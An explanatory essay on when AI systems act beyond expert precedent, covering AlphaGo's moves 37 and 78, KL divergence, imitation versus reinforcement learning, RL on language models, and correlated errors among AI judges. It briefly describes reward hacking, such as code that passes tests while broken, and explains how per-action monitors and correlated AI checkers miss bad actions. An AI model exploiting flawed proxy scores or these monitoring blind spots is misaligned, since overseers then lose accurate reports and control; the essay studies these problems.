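# When an AI should do things no human expert has ever demonstrated

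## What it means to act without expert precedent

An AI system acts without expert precedent when it does something that trusted experts have never done, or would almost never do, in a comparable situation. A system that only copies experts should rarely do this, but one that learns from a score, such as games won or tests passed, may do it often. Some of these departures turn out to be discoveries and others mistakes, and it can be very hard to tell which when the system acts.

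The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one.

### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down toward the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it unusually high, on the fifth line from the edge, where it seemed to give Lee territory instead of limiting it, as Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves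 later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply, according to Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017). The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that he told the press conference afterwards that he was "quite speechless" and had at no point felt he was leading. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

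Three days later, with the match already lost, Lee played a surprising move of his own. Move 78 in game four was a wedge, a stone placed between enemy stones, in a part of the board that looked settled. Google gives it the same odds, 1 in 10,000. In the Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude reports an interview in which Hassabis gave a similar figure, less than 1 in 10,000.

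AlphaGo's answer, move 79, was a blunder. The program's "value network", which estimates its chance of winning, put that chance at about 70% at that point, and the estimate dropped only at move 87, according to tweets by Hassabis that appear in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). Hassabis first wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the network's output. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

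Move 78 was probably not a good move in the strict sense. Go Magic notes that modern engines still rate Black, AlphaGo's side, comfortably ahead after it, and AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo, a later program, would have kept Black's lead from there. Lee's move won because AlphaGo replied badly. The forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover, summarizes a talk from the June after the match in which Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, offered two possible reasons for the bad reply. The right answer may have been too deep in the tree of possible continuations, or the training data may have held too few similar positions. Huang added that the latest version got it right.

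So the two most famous moves of the match had roughly the same odds, though one was sound and the other won despite being unsound.

### Policies, and two ways to learn one

Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so most games reach one that no record contains. A useful definition of precedent therefore can't require an exact match. It has to include recorded cases of a trusted expert taking an action in a comparable situation, and a person or a machine has to judge which situations are comparable.

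AlphaGo used a neural network as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's support in a situation is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. AlphaGo's policy network gave some probability to every legal move, so a move like move 37 was in its support, but with very low probability. Neural networks usually behave this way, so an action that departs from precedent is usually very improbable under the policy but seldom strictly impossible.

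A system can get a policy through imitation learning, in which it studies examples of what experts did and learns to do the same. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how training began this way for the version of AlphaGo that preceded the Seoul match. Its developers trained a network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time; the best earlier result was 44.4%. Imitation limits how good a system can become. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, says that designers generally do not intend such a system to outperform its expert, though it lists exceptions that add another mechanism for improvement.

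The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Silver and colleagues made a copy of the imitating network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended, so it was not rewarded for playing like a human. The retrained network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of their games. *AlphaGo*, Google's announcement of the program, said the goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them". The search that produced Move 37 weighed a move's estimated value against how likely a human was to play it, and Move 37's value had to be high enough to outweigh that low likelihood.

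The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an estimate, presumably from a network trained on human games, not a count. According to the wineandgolover thread's summary of Huang's talk, the training games came from players ranked 5 dan and up on the server, who are mostly strong amateurs rather than professionals like Lee Sedol. The choice of players affects which moves later count as departures from precedent.

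### Measuring the distance

People who want to limit how far a system strays need a number for "how far". The standard one is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Call the trusted or human-like policy from which one measures the base policy, and write β(a) for the probability it gives to action a in some situation. Write π(a) for the probability that the system's own policy gives to the same action. Then

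D(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) ),

where the sum runs over all the actions that π might take. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

An observer could watch the system and try to work out whether the base policy is choosing its actions. Each action is a piece of evidence, and its weight is the logarithm of how many times more likely the action is under π than under β. KL divergence is the average weight per action.

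If a system always plays a move that the base policy plays once in 10,000 times, the sum has a single term, with π(a) = 1 and β(a) = 0.0001, so the divergence is ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. If the base policy plays the move half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If the base policy gives the move zero probability, the divergence is infinite, because the move lies outside the support.

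KL divergence measures how much a system differs from the base policy, but not whether the difference is an improvement. If we take Google's odds at face value, a system that always played move 37 and a system that always played move 78 would each score 9.2 nats in their respective positions. So would a system that always wasted a stone in some corner where one player in 10,000 might absent-mindedly put it.

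### Four things people call novel

Moves 37 and 78 are each a single new action. A monitor could in principle catch each one immediately, because the surprise is confined to one move with one probability.

A system can also combine familiar actions in a new sequence. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) gives the example of an early invasion at the 3-3 point, the spot three lines in from both edges of a corner. Every Go player knew the invasion, but textbooks advised against it in the opening because the usual follow-up gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo played the invasion but left out some of the follow-up exchanges, and at least one professional soon tried this in an official game. AlphaGo also had its own line in the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of corner sequences, and the Korean professional Kim Jiseok used that line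 in a tournament game and won.

Sequences are awkward for anyone checking actions one at a time. Suppose a system always plays a certain run of ten moves, and the base policy would choose each of them one time in three. No single move looks strange, at about 1.1 nats apiece. The whole run has a chance of about 1 in 59,000 under the base policy, and the total comes to 11 nats, more than for move 37. (The total is also a little unfair to the system, since a perfectly ordinary player with fixed habits would run up the same bill.)

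An AI can also find a new method for a familiar result. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, found a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Hassabis calls this its own "Move 37 moment". The steps were new, but the correct product of two matrices doesn't depend on the method, so a checker can compare the answer with the one the old method gives. This kind of novelty is fairly easy to handle when only the result matters. A new way of cutting costs in a hospital would be harder, because the method would have effects besides the savings.

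The hardest case is when an AI produces a new kind of outcome. Hassabis argues that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found a new strategy within Go. People would have no earlier answer to compare such an invention with and no agreed way to score it, so they would first have to decide whether they wanted it.

The borders between these are blurry. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, an ancient type of move, and only its place on the board was strange. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo reviewed the game and would have played one other exchange first and then the same move, so the novelty of even this textbook example depends partly on the order of moves.

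### Novel, superhuman, incomprehensible

People discussing move 37 tend to conflate three properties. The move was new, it came from a player stronger than any human, and at first nobody understood it. A move can easily have one of these properties without the others.

Move 78 was as novel as move 37, but a human found it. If later engines' evaluations are correct, it was not superhuman in quality either. Conversely, much superhuman play looks ordinary. AlphaGo learned from human games and, according to Baker and Fan, usually followed the standard corner sequences. A player can be stronger than everyone else by choosing more accurately among known moves, and a filter for unusual moves would not detect this.

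A new move also need not baffle experts. In *Game 5*, the official commentary, the European champion Fan Hui writes that AlphaGo's move 40 in the last game was beyond what the experts had imagined, but that they all agreed it was right once they saw it. They did not agree about the exchange AlphaGo made at move 58, which let Lee kill a group of its stones and looked like a repeat of the disaster in game four. Fan checked the data and found that the program's estimated chance of winning had barely changed. He still calls the exchange foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game there. But the dead stones turned out to have some use, and AlphaGo won.

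Observers could not always have trusted the program's estimate. Trusting it would have worked in game five, but the estimate was also steady in game four, at about 70%, just as AlphaGo was making the mistakes that lost it the game.

An AI's action can also stop being unprecedented once human experts adopt it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) cites work that compared the moves in 300 years of human games with those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such programs became public.

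It does not always go that way, as Brinkmann and colleagues' own experiment shows. They gave 177 people small maps of six points joined by arrows, each arrow worth a gain or a loss, and asked for the best route of eight steps. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a big loss, even when a bigger gain follows. The researchers arranged players in chains of eight, each seeing the previous player's route, and in half of the chains they replaced the second player with an algorithm that had the opposite bias. They had tuned the algorithm to be about as good as a person overall, and every player could see the whole map and all the payoffs, so its routes were unusual but neither superhuman nor hard to understand. Seeing the algorithm's route helped the next player do better, but the gain disappeared within a few more players, because people copied routes that went against their habits less faithfully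 than other routes.

### When the score is not the goal

AlphaGo's departures from expert play were unusually easy to judge because the rules of Go define winning exactly. The +1 or −1 at the end of a game was exactly what the designers wanted the program to optimize, so even when it misjudged its chances of winning, it was pursuing the right goal. When its value network misjudged move 79, the rest of the game exposed the error within minutes or hours, and the damage was one loss in a match AlphaGo had already won.

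Most tasks have no such ending. A drug-design system may instead optimize predicted binding strength, a coding system the number of tests passed, and a chatbot the ratings people give its answers. These are proxy scores, measured quantities that may differ from what people want. A drug can bind strongly without curing anyone, and broken code can pass its tests. A system that searches widely enough for high scores may find solutions that score well without doing what people want, and the score rewards it for keeping them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

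A flawed proxy allows a kind of error that Go does not have. After move 78, AlphaGo's estimate of its chances eventually fell because later play showed it was wrong. With a flawed proxy, the score can stay high to the end. Someone reading the record would then see an action no expert would have taken and an excellent result, just as they would after a real discovery. A rule against anything experts do less than once in 1,000 times would block actions that exploit the flaw, provided those actions look strange, but it would also have blocked move 37, while a rule that allows whatever scores well would allow both.

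## How systems come to outperform the experts they learned from

The simplest way for a system to outperform its teachers needs no new moves: it can keep their good habits and drop their lapses.

### Voting away mistakes

Suppose three chess players face the same position. Each plays the good move 40% of the time and a bad move the other 60%, and each always makes a different bad move from the other two. A network that imitates all three perfectly learns the average of their habits, which is 40% for the good move and 20% for each of the three bad ones. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, it plays exactly as well as its teachers.

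Designers can change this with temperature, a setting that makes a network's choices more or less random without retraining it. If β(a) is the probability that the imitating network gives to action a, and τ is the temperature, the adjusted probability is

p(a) = β(a)^(1/τ) / Σ β(b)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to 1, so the good move goes from 40% to 57%. At a temperature of 0.1 it gets 99.7%.

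This amounts to a vote, because all three players sometimes choose the good move, whereas only one player chooses each bad move. But voting cancels only the mistakes that people don't share. If all three had the same favorite bad move, its average probability would be 60%, and at a temperature of 0.1 the network would play it about 98% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on chess in *Transcendence*. They first proved that an ideal imitator can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1, at least if it learns equally from all of them, because its expected reward is then the average of theirs. They then trained networks on the text of games from Lichess, a free chess site, without showing them a board or giving them the rules. Each network learned only from players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, and then played 300 games against easy settings of the chess program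 Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The successful networks seem to have gained most in a few critical positions. For the network with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder. The researchers found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated group, which may explain the failure. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. If so, many players share the errors that remain at 1500. Voting stopped helping well within the amateur range, and it is hard to see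 how it could produce a player much better than a champion from champions' games.

Voting also produces a large KL divergence between the network and the crowd, because small differences add up over a game even when every move is familiar.

Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Under the formula, an action with probability zero stays at zero at any temperature, so reweighting can never select an action that the model never proposes. Neural networks seldom give exact zeros, but a low temperature makes rare actions even rarer. If a popular move has a probability of 40% and a strange one has 1 in 10,000, the popular move is 4,000 times as likely. At a temperature of 0.5, it becomes 16 million times as likely. A vote among humans would have rejected move 37, so a system needs some other information about which moves are good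 in order to find moves like it.

### Working out what the expert was after

Someone who watches a clumsy player can often tell what the player is trying to do, and then do it better. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) built a method called D-REX on this idea in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*.

The method begins with a network that copies recorded play, then makes its play worse by replacing a fraction of its actions with random ones. The Atari experiments used five noise levels, ranging from 2% to 100% random actions, and made 20 recordings at each. More noise nearly always means worse play, so these new recordings can be ranked by noise level without anyone scoring them.

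A second network then learns a reward for each moment of play. If the moments of two recordings add up to totals R₁ and R₂, the method treats the probability that the second recording is better as

e^(R₂) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

and training raises this number whenever the second recording had less noise. In the submarine game Seaquest, for instance, the network learned a large penalty for being about to hit an enemy. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a new player to collect as much of the learned reward as possible. The new player can avoid collisions far more consistently than the demonstrator did, because it pursues the apparent aim and not the demonstrator's exact actions.

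The demonstrators were partly trained programs, not people, and each supplied ten recordings per game. The copying and D-REX columns below give average scores from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | Plain copying | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
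| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven games. The exception was Pong, where the demonstrator won by about four points on average and the player D-REX trained lost by nine or ten. The largest gain, in Q*bert, came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q*bert, the average gain over the best demonstration was 39%.

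Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator:

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

The left side is how far the demonstrator's expected total reward, J_D, falls short of the best possible, J*. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the new player's behavior is from the best possible player's, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment. The number γ, slightly below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, an error of only 0.01 per moment adds 2 to the right side. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, because the left side is larger, and it can't be met when the demonstrator is perfect. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system might still improve on a very good demonstrator without meeting it, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

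A later method relies less on guesswork and rewards the system for novelty. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combined a reward for imitation with bonuses for reaching situations that the demonstrations or the system's own recent play had not covered. The system beat the demonstrator, again a trained program, in all six Atari games they tried, with 5.3 times its score on average. With the imitation reward alone, the system beat the demonstrator in one game and averaged 0.37 times its score, while with the novelty bonuses alone it won in five games and averaged 4.7 times. Most of the gain seems to have come from exploring. Zhao and colleagues warn that the method assumes seeking novelty helps with the task. That is often true of Atari games, where a new screen usually means progress, but it would probably be a bad assumption for a hospital's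 scheduling system.

### Searching past the human prior

AlphaGo had a further advantage over its teachers, because it could look ahead and check where a move led. Before each move it ran many simulations of how the game might continue. At each position s within a simulation, according to Silver and colleagues, it followed the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

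Q is the average result of the simulations that have included the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the prior, the probability that the network trained on human games assigns to the move, so it estimates how likely a human player is to choose it. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have included the move, N(s) is the number that have included any move from the position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term.

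That second term is a bonus for moves the search has not yet explored much. It is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the search simulates the move more often. The search therefore starts with the moves humans tend to play, then increasingly favors those that produce the best results.

When a simulation reached the edge of the positions already explored, AlphaGo evaluated the new position in two ways. Its value network estimated the winner, and a fast, crude policy played the game to the end. The program averaged the two results, then updated Q and N for every move on the path. When its time was up, it played the move with the most simulations, which is not always the move with the highest Q.

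Suppose c is 5 and only two moves matter. An ordinary move has a prior of 0.5 and a steady Q of 0.1, a slight advantage. A strange move has a prior of 1 in 10,000, Google's figure for move 37, and its Q starts at 0 because the search hasn't tried it yet. The other numbers are invented. At first the search uses all its simulations on the ordinary move. The strange move's bonus grows with the square root of the total number of simulations, and after about 49,500 it reaches 0.111, just above the ordinary move's sum of Q and bonus, so the search tries the strange move.

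If the results come back at 0.3, the strange move's Q is high enough for it to be chosen without the bonus, and nearly all further simulations go to it. After about 49,500 more, it has more simulations than the ordinary move, so AlphaGo plays it. If time had run out at 60,000 total simulations, AlphaGo would have played the ordinary move even though its estimates favored the strange one.

A low prior means the search takes longer to try a move, but it doesn't rule the move out. In the same example, a move with a prior of 1 in 1,000 is first tried after about 1,200 simulations, and a move with a prior of 1 in 100,000 after about 4 million. The search also uses the extra simulations to examine the opponent's replies more deeply, so a move that is good only at first glance tends to lose its lead, although AlphaGo's collapse after move 78 shows that this doesn't always happen in time.

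More search made AlphaGo stronger. Silver and colleagues report that the version running on many machines won 77% of its games against the version on one machine. The program got worse when they replaced the network that suggested moves, which was trained on human games, with one that had improved through self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player on its own. They presume this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The final AlphaGo used a network trained on human games to suggest moves and one trained on self-play games to evaluate positions.

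### Doing without the experts

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started from random play with only the rules, and one network supplied both the prior and the value estimate. The search improved on the network's initial move choices, since looking ahead usually finds a better move than evaluating only the current position. Training then moved the network's prior toward the moves the search had favored and its value estimate toward the actual winner, which improved the next search. After three days and about 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

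AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later favored others that humans did not play. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

In AlphaGo Zero's search formula, P now reflects how strongly earlier rounds of the program's own search favored a move, rather than how likely a human would be to play it. The program contains no model of human players, so measuring how far it strayed from human play would require building one separately. It could safely depart from human precedent because the rules of Go give any program a perfect simulator and a perfect score.

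AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind program-finder from the previous section, is somewhere in between. Language models trained on human text and code suggest changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each changed version. The system stores good programs in a database and shows some of them, with their scores, to the language models, which suggest further changes. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for a method from 1969.

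Repeated selection gets around much of the limit on reweighting. Suppose a program differs from a familiar one by 20 changes, and a language model suggests each correct change once in 100 tries. The chance of getting all 20 at once is 1 in 10^40, so in practice it would never happen. But if the evaluator scores each correct change as an improvement, the system can keep the changes as it finds them, and it needs only about 2,000 tries in total. No single suggestion has to be very unlikely. This works only if the score rises along the way. If the first 19 changes don't raise it, the system has no basis for keeping them and must again find all 20 at once.

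### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by humans, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers call the result a base model. Developers then often train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers agree that this raises scores, but since 2025 they have argued over whether the trained model can do things the base model could not, or only does reliably what the base model did occasionally.

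The usual training method gives some reason to suspect the second. It compares attempts at the same problem with one another. If attempt i gets reward rᵢ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. If 2 of 16 attempts are right, each of those gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, and training shifts the model accordingly. If all 16 are wrong, every rᵢ equals the average and every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the hardest problems then teach the model nothing, although they are the ones where it most needs new ideas.

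The sceptics' main test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time and the trained model solves it 60% of the time, the gap between them is large at k = 1. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, so the gap nearly vanishes. A large k therefore tests whether a model can solve a problem at all, rather than how reliably it does so.

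Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Training had apparently eliminated some rare correct solutions, much like the narrowing that Silver and colleagues suspected in AlphaGo.

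A model with enough attempts will guess some answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school-level questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The figure for the trained model was 23 of 25. They also found that the base model already gave reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions.

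Later work with other methods mostly agrees. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts at each problem solved all 29 that had seemed solvable only after training. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from and split each gain into three parts: finishing within the length limit, answering correctly more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. To allow for luck, Yang subtracted the reverse cases, in which only the starting model succeeded. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% held up on resampling or a close reading.

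That correction matters for other reports of new abilities. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) analyzes software tasks that the base model failed on every attempt and the trained model passed at least once. These tasks are useful for studying what changed, but the trained model could also pass once by chance.

This "concentrating" is more selective than the sharpening that lowering the temperature produces. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate the effect of training that had raised a small model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model's distribution over whole answers gave no consistent gain. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.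 This raised the rate to 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover about a third of the gain. Nearly all of the trained model's advantage therefore came from a small share of token choices, and the base model's own preferences were not enough to identify them.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from problems that the starting model fails completely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old online game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training text. Their starting model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning stalled, as the formula for the advantage predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Training with partial credit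 alone also stalled, with almost no complete solutions, but it improved the model enough that they could switch back to rewarding only complete ones. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family.

Failing 128 times does not prove that a model's chance of success is zero. If the test covered all 100 puzzles in the test set, that makes 12,800 failures, which suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. The rate could still be 1 in 10,000, the odds of move 37, but a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is not much use to anyone who can't make that many attempts.

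Cai and colleagues dealt with the missing signal differently, by showing the model a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems near or beyond its limit and then resuming reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that the limit can move, though some of the gain came from the teacher's help.

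Researchers also disagree about whether a combination of old skills counts as a new skill, and how easily models learn to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and they regard the result as a new skill. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Their trained models succeeded with arrangements of steps that had not occurred in training, an improvement that the researchers say pass@k does not reveal. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained on two-part problems learned to solve chains of three to five parts only if it had seen some two-part examples beforehand. Without them it learned nothing, although it had every individual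 skill. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills, little success in combining them, and accuracy near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. When the models that mastered the robot puzzles were trained on another set of programming tasks, what they learned carried over to harder and recombined versions, but they too mostly failed when a task needed an unconventional idea.

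Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, across responses, of the ideal policy's probability to the base model's. If the ideal policy gives some answer a probability of one half and the base model gives it one in a billion, the coefficient is at least 500 million. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of samples any algorithm must draw grows at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on how closely training ties the model to the base. Under extra assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step needs good coverage only of each next token, not the whole answer. AlphaEvolve benefits similarly when its evaluator rewards each small improvement, and partial credit helped in a comparable way on the robot puzzles.

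The sceptics seem to be right about the most common kind of training, which rewards only final answers and starts from whatever the base model produces. But they are wrong if they mean that reinforcement learning can never do more. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) takes a middle position, that longer or better-ordered training goes further but still builds new strategies out of skills the base model has. Most of the tests used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how well their results apply to the far larger systems behind the new mathematical proofs of 2026.

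Even the sceptics' account is only mildly reassuring to anyone worried about unprecedented actions. Suppose a base model takes some action once in 1,000 attempts, and training raises that to nine times in ten. The trained model's divergence from the base model is about 5.9 nats, and people who had watched the base model for weeks might never have seen the action that they now see almost every time. Yet the sceptics would say the model has learned nothing new, because the action was already in the base model's support. That support also includes many actions that no trusted expert has ever taken, because the base model learned from text by all sorts of people, not just experts.

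## Why a high score for an untried action is weak evidence

When a system gives its highest score to an action that no expert has taken, either the experts missed a good option or the score is wrong. Which is more likely depends heavily on how common good untried options are, and this is easy to forget when looking at one impressive result.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose 2% of the untried actions a system proposes are better than what experts do. A check, such as a simulation or a review by another AI model, passes 90% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 are good, and 18 of those pass. The other 980 are bad, and 49 of those pass. So only 18 of the 67 proposals that pass, or 27%, are good.

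This is a fairly good check. Passing it multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 18 (90% divided by 5%), but the odds started at 1 to 49. Passing a second check of the same quality multiplies them by 18 again, if its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. About 16 good proposals and 2.5 bad ones then pass both checks, so 87% of those that pass are good.

The word "unrelated" matters a great deal here. Two checks with the same blind spot will pass many of the same bad proposals. Write p₁ and p₂ for the rates at which the two checks pass bad proposals, and ρ for the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both pass a bad proposal as

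p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If ρ is 0, only the first term remains, which is 0.25% in the example. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge the same true and false statements, and found a ρ of about 0.25 for the models' written answers and 0.28 for judgments read from their internal activity. A ρ of 0.28 raises the probability to 1.58%. About 15 bad proposals then pass both checks instead of 2.5. If errors on good proposals are correlated to the same degree, the share of good proposals among those that pass drops from 87% to about 52%.

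One remedy is to use models from different developers. In one of the paper's comparisons, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still accepted the same false statement almost as often (8.9% of the time across model families, compared with 9.8% within them). Those models each made many mistakes, so they would often have been wrong together by chance. When checks are as accurate as the ones in the example, the correlation causes most of the joint errors, so using models from different developers should help more.

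Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that 100 people had also answered. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation on the main set of questions was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

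Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity.

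All these studies used questions with known answers. Nobody can fully measure the correlation for untried actions until someone tries them. Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the answers, by asking models about a statement and its opposite. If two models both label "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, they share an error. But if both label only the false statement as true, their answers are consistent, so this method can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth.

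### The optimizer's curse

In the example so far, proposals arrived at random. In practice, a system usually proposes the highest-scoring of many actions, which favors actions whose scores are too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

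In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 100 such options the expected disappointment is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. A system that considers more options will therefore tend to find higher scores even if every option is worthless. The effect is smaller when the options differ a lot in true value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) fixed some wrong numbers in the paper but didn't change this pattern.

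The curse is worse for untried actions because their scores are usually noisier. Suppose a system compares ten familiar actions, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, with ten untried ones, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Even if all twenty are equally good, an untried action will get the highest score more than 99% of the time. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring action would almost always conclude that the experts had missed a better option.

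The standard correction is to pull each estimate back toward the average, and to pull noisier estimates back further. If true values and noise are both normally distributed and average zero, then an action with score s has an expected true value of

s · Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

Suppose the true values of actions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A familiar action with a score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6. An untried action with a score of 3 and a noise variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.6, so the familiar action is the better choice despite its lower score. This correction for noise requires knowing how noisy the score is for actions nobody has tried. It also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites an analysis of "catastrophic" effects when such errors are more common.

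### When more optimization makes things worse

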